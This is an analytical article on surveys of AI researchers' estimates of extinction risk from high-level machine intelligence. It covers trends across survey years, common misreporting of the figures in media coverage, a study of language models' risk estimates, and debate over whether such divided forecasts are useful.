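The drop in the mean for "extremely bad" doesn't show that researchers became less worried about extinction. The mean for the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for the loss-of-control version fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. Both changes are well within the sampling error of the small 2022 groups. In the five-category question, most of the probability that "extremely bad" lost went to "on balance good" and "more or less neutral", which gained three points each. The mean for "extremely good" fell by one point, so respondents moved away from extreme outcomes more than they became optimistic.

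The median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but so many answers are round numbers that a small change in opinion can move the median this much. If three or four people in every hundred had switched from 5% to 10%, the median would have doubled and the mean would have risen by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

The mean rose by more, from 16.2% to 18.3%, but chance could account for some of that. Across all three versions of the question, Portfolio gives a 2024 mean of 18.2%, and the 2023 results give a combined mean of 16.6%. If the answers were as widely spread in 2024 as in 2023, and the mix of versions was the same, the difference is about twice its standard error. A small rise is therefore likely, but it could come from a slight change in who responds, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%.

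The clearest trend in the series is that forecasts of HLMI have moved earlier. The combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023, and Portfolio reports 2042 for 2024. Grace and colleagues tested the change from 2022 to 2023 among respondents who gave a number of years for a fixed probability, and found that chance alone would produce such a difference about once in 10,000 tries. Forecasts for the automation of every occupation moved later between 2016 and 2022, from 2136 to 2164, but have moved earlier since then.

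Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority also rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, far more than sampling error would explain. The later increases, to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, are small enough to be chance. The median for "extremely good" halved from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. This drop is harder to interpret, because a median can jump between round numbers and Grace and colleagues don't give a mean for 2016.

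### How the figures change in retelling

Researchers sometimes name the wrong statistic, as IFLScience did when it called the 2023 median a mean. ESPAI's 2047 forecast is the year in which the average of all the respondents' probability curves for HLMI reaches 50%, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it as a "median estimate" of when HLMI has a 50% chance of existing. The middle respondent may have given a different year.

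Other retellings describe a different event from the one respondents were asked about. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* begins with a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The median answer was 5% for the general question, which doesn't mention control, and 10% for the version that does. Both versions also include permanent and severe disempowerment, so "wipe out humanity" describes only part of what respondents were estimating.

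Dropping "at least" also changes a result. According to Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, almost 58% of researchers thought there was "a 5 per cent chance" of extinction or another extremely bad outcome, but they had given at least 5%. Since 38% of respondents gave 10% or more, no more than about 20% can have given exactly 5%. TIME kept both qualifications, writing that a majority saw "an at least 5% chance" of extinction "or similarly severe outcomes".

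Even people who know the survey well leave out the assumption that HLMI exists. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, cites the 5% for "extremely bad" without mentioning it. AI Impacts also omits it in its summary of the 2023 results, which combines the five-category question with the three direct ones in a single finding about "advanced AI". Grace and colleagues wrote of "superhuman AI" in the abstract of their 2024 preprint and changed this to high-level machine intelligence in the published version. Without the condition, readers will take the figure as the overall chance of disaster, which would also account for the possibility that HLMI never arrives.

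A summary can also present one person's estimate as a group's. In September 2026, the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI "within the next decade" at more than 10%. The summary at the top of the article attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the period to "this decade", which had less than five years left.

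Mistakes don't always exaggerate the danger. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, also from September 2026, reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years. But Saeri and colleagues had found a mean of at least 10% for each of 18 separate risks. The chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe can't be lower than the chance for the likeliest, which had a mean of 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, it would be

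1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

The risks are surely not independent, and different experts rated different risks, so 85% can't be quoted as the study's result. But 10% is too low as a summary.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the 18 risks correctly. It then mentions a forecasting tournament's estimate of "near 3 per cent" for the chance of extinction from AI this century, without explaining that this was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median in the same tournament was 0.38%.

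### Answers from language models

Some readers will ask a chatbot instead of looking up a survey. In November 2026, Kauk queried 241 language models from 33 developers, repeating every query five times. Almost any model's answer will be close to the models' median of 10%, whereas many researchers' answers are far from the researchers' median of 5%.

Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. They plausibly reflect an average of what people have written about the subject, shaped by developers' training to influence how a model behaves. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities in 18% of their explanations. The match with the researchers' 2024 median of 10% is probably a coincidence, because AI Impacts published that result in September 2026 and half of the models came out before 5 March that year.

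Newer models' estimates are even closer together, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points among models released since 5 March 2026, compared with 5.5 points among those released earlier. Kauk suggests that newer models may be better at assessing their own abilities, but they may also share more training data, including published estimates. More expensive models gave higher estimates, typically 13.2% for the most expensive and 7% for the cheapest. However, price is only a rough guide to ability, and Kauk used only one prompt, in English.

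Someone who asks several chatbots will probably get answers near 10% and could easily conclude that experts broadly agree on that number, which is the false consensus Kauk warns about. Citing the chatbots as support for the survey could also count some opinions twice, since the chatbots may have learned their answers partly from surveys like ESPAI.

### Whether divided answers are useful

Katja Grace and her critics agree that the forecasts are unreliable but disagree about whether they are useful. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that the forecasts refute the belief that nobody working in AI worries about extinction. She calls the numbers "rough estimates" and thinks they are often a better reason for urgent analysis of the problem than for acting on the exact figures. In an article carried by Jimmys Post, she also told a reporter that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much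 more telling than the exact percentage.

About 1,570 respondents (58%) gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. Whatever the non-respondents think, that is enough to show that many AI researchers see a danger, which is all Grace's argument requires. The claim that most AI researchers see a danger is less secure, because it also depends on the views of the 85% who didn't respond.

People who think the danger is exaggerated can find support in the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked 671 participants in 2023 to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". This is compatible with the other results, since a researcher can think that most public fears come from misunderstanding and still give disaster a 5% probability.

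Émile Torres, a critic quoted in the same article as Grace, objects that many AI experts "don't have a good track record" of forecasting AI. Grace and colleagues say, according to the article, that the 2016 survey predicted milestones fairly well. That is some reason to trust researchers about what AI will be able to do in the next few years, but a much weaker reason to trust them about the long-run effects of HLMI.

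In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with such answers. He argues that an expert consensus is usually worth trusting, but that the quartiles of the 2024 survey (1%, 10% and 25%) show a field that "can't agree on anything". He is right that a reader can't safely take any single number from the survey, but three quarters of the respondents do agree that the risk is at least 1%. One of his readers comments that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That is persuasive for anyone who would accept burdensome precautions against a 1% risk. Hanania's objection is stronger for precautions that make sense only if the risk is at least, say, 10%, because the respondents are split almost evenly on whether it is.

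Another reader of Hanania's article points out that some low estimates may already assume that governments will restrict AI. ESPAI doesn't tell respondents what to assume about regulation. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 30% without strict rules and 2% with them, and thinks there is a 90% chance that governments will adopt them. Her overall estimate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

She would probably write 5%. But she puts the risk at 30% if the rules are rejected, so a politician who cited her answer as a reason to reject them would be choosing the higher risk.

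### A fair report of one result

The example below is a short and fair report of the 2023 survey result for "extremely bad". It gives both the mean and the median because the gap between them shows that some respondents gave much higher answers than most. It also keeps the survey's label, since nobody knows exactly which outcomes respondents included.

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2,704 who answered put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 9% on average. The median was 5%, but 38% of respondents gave 10% or more. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and nobody can yet check their personal judgments against events. When the same survey asked directly about AI causing extinction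 or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the average answer was 16%.
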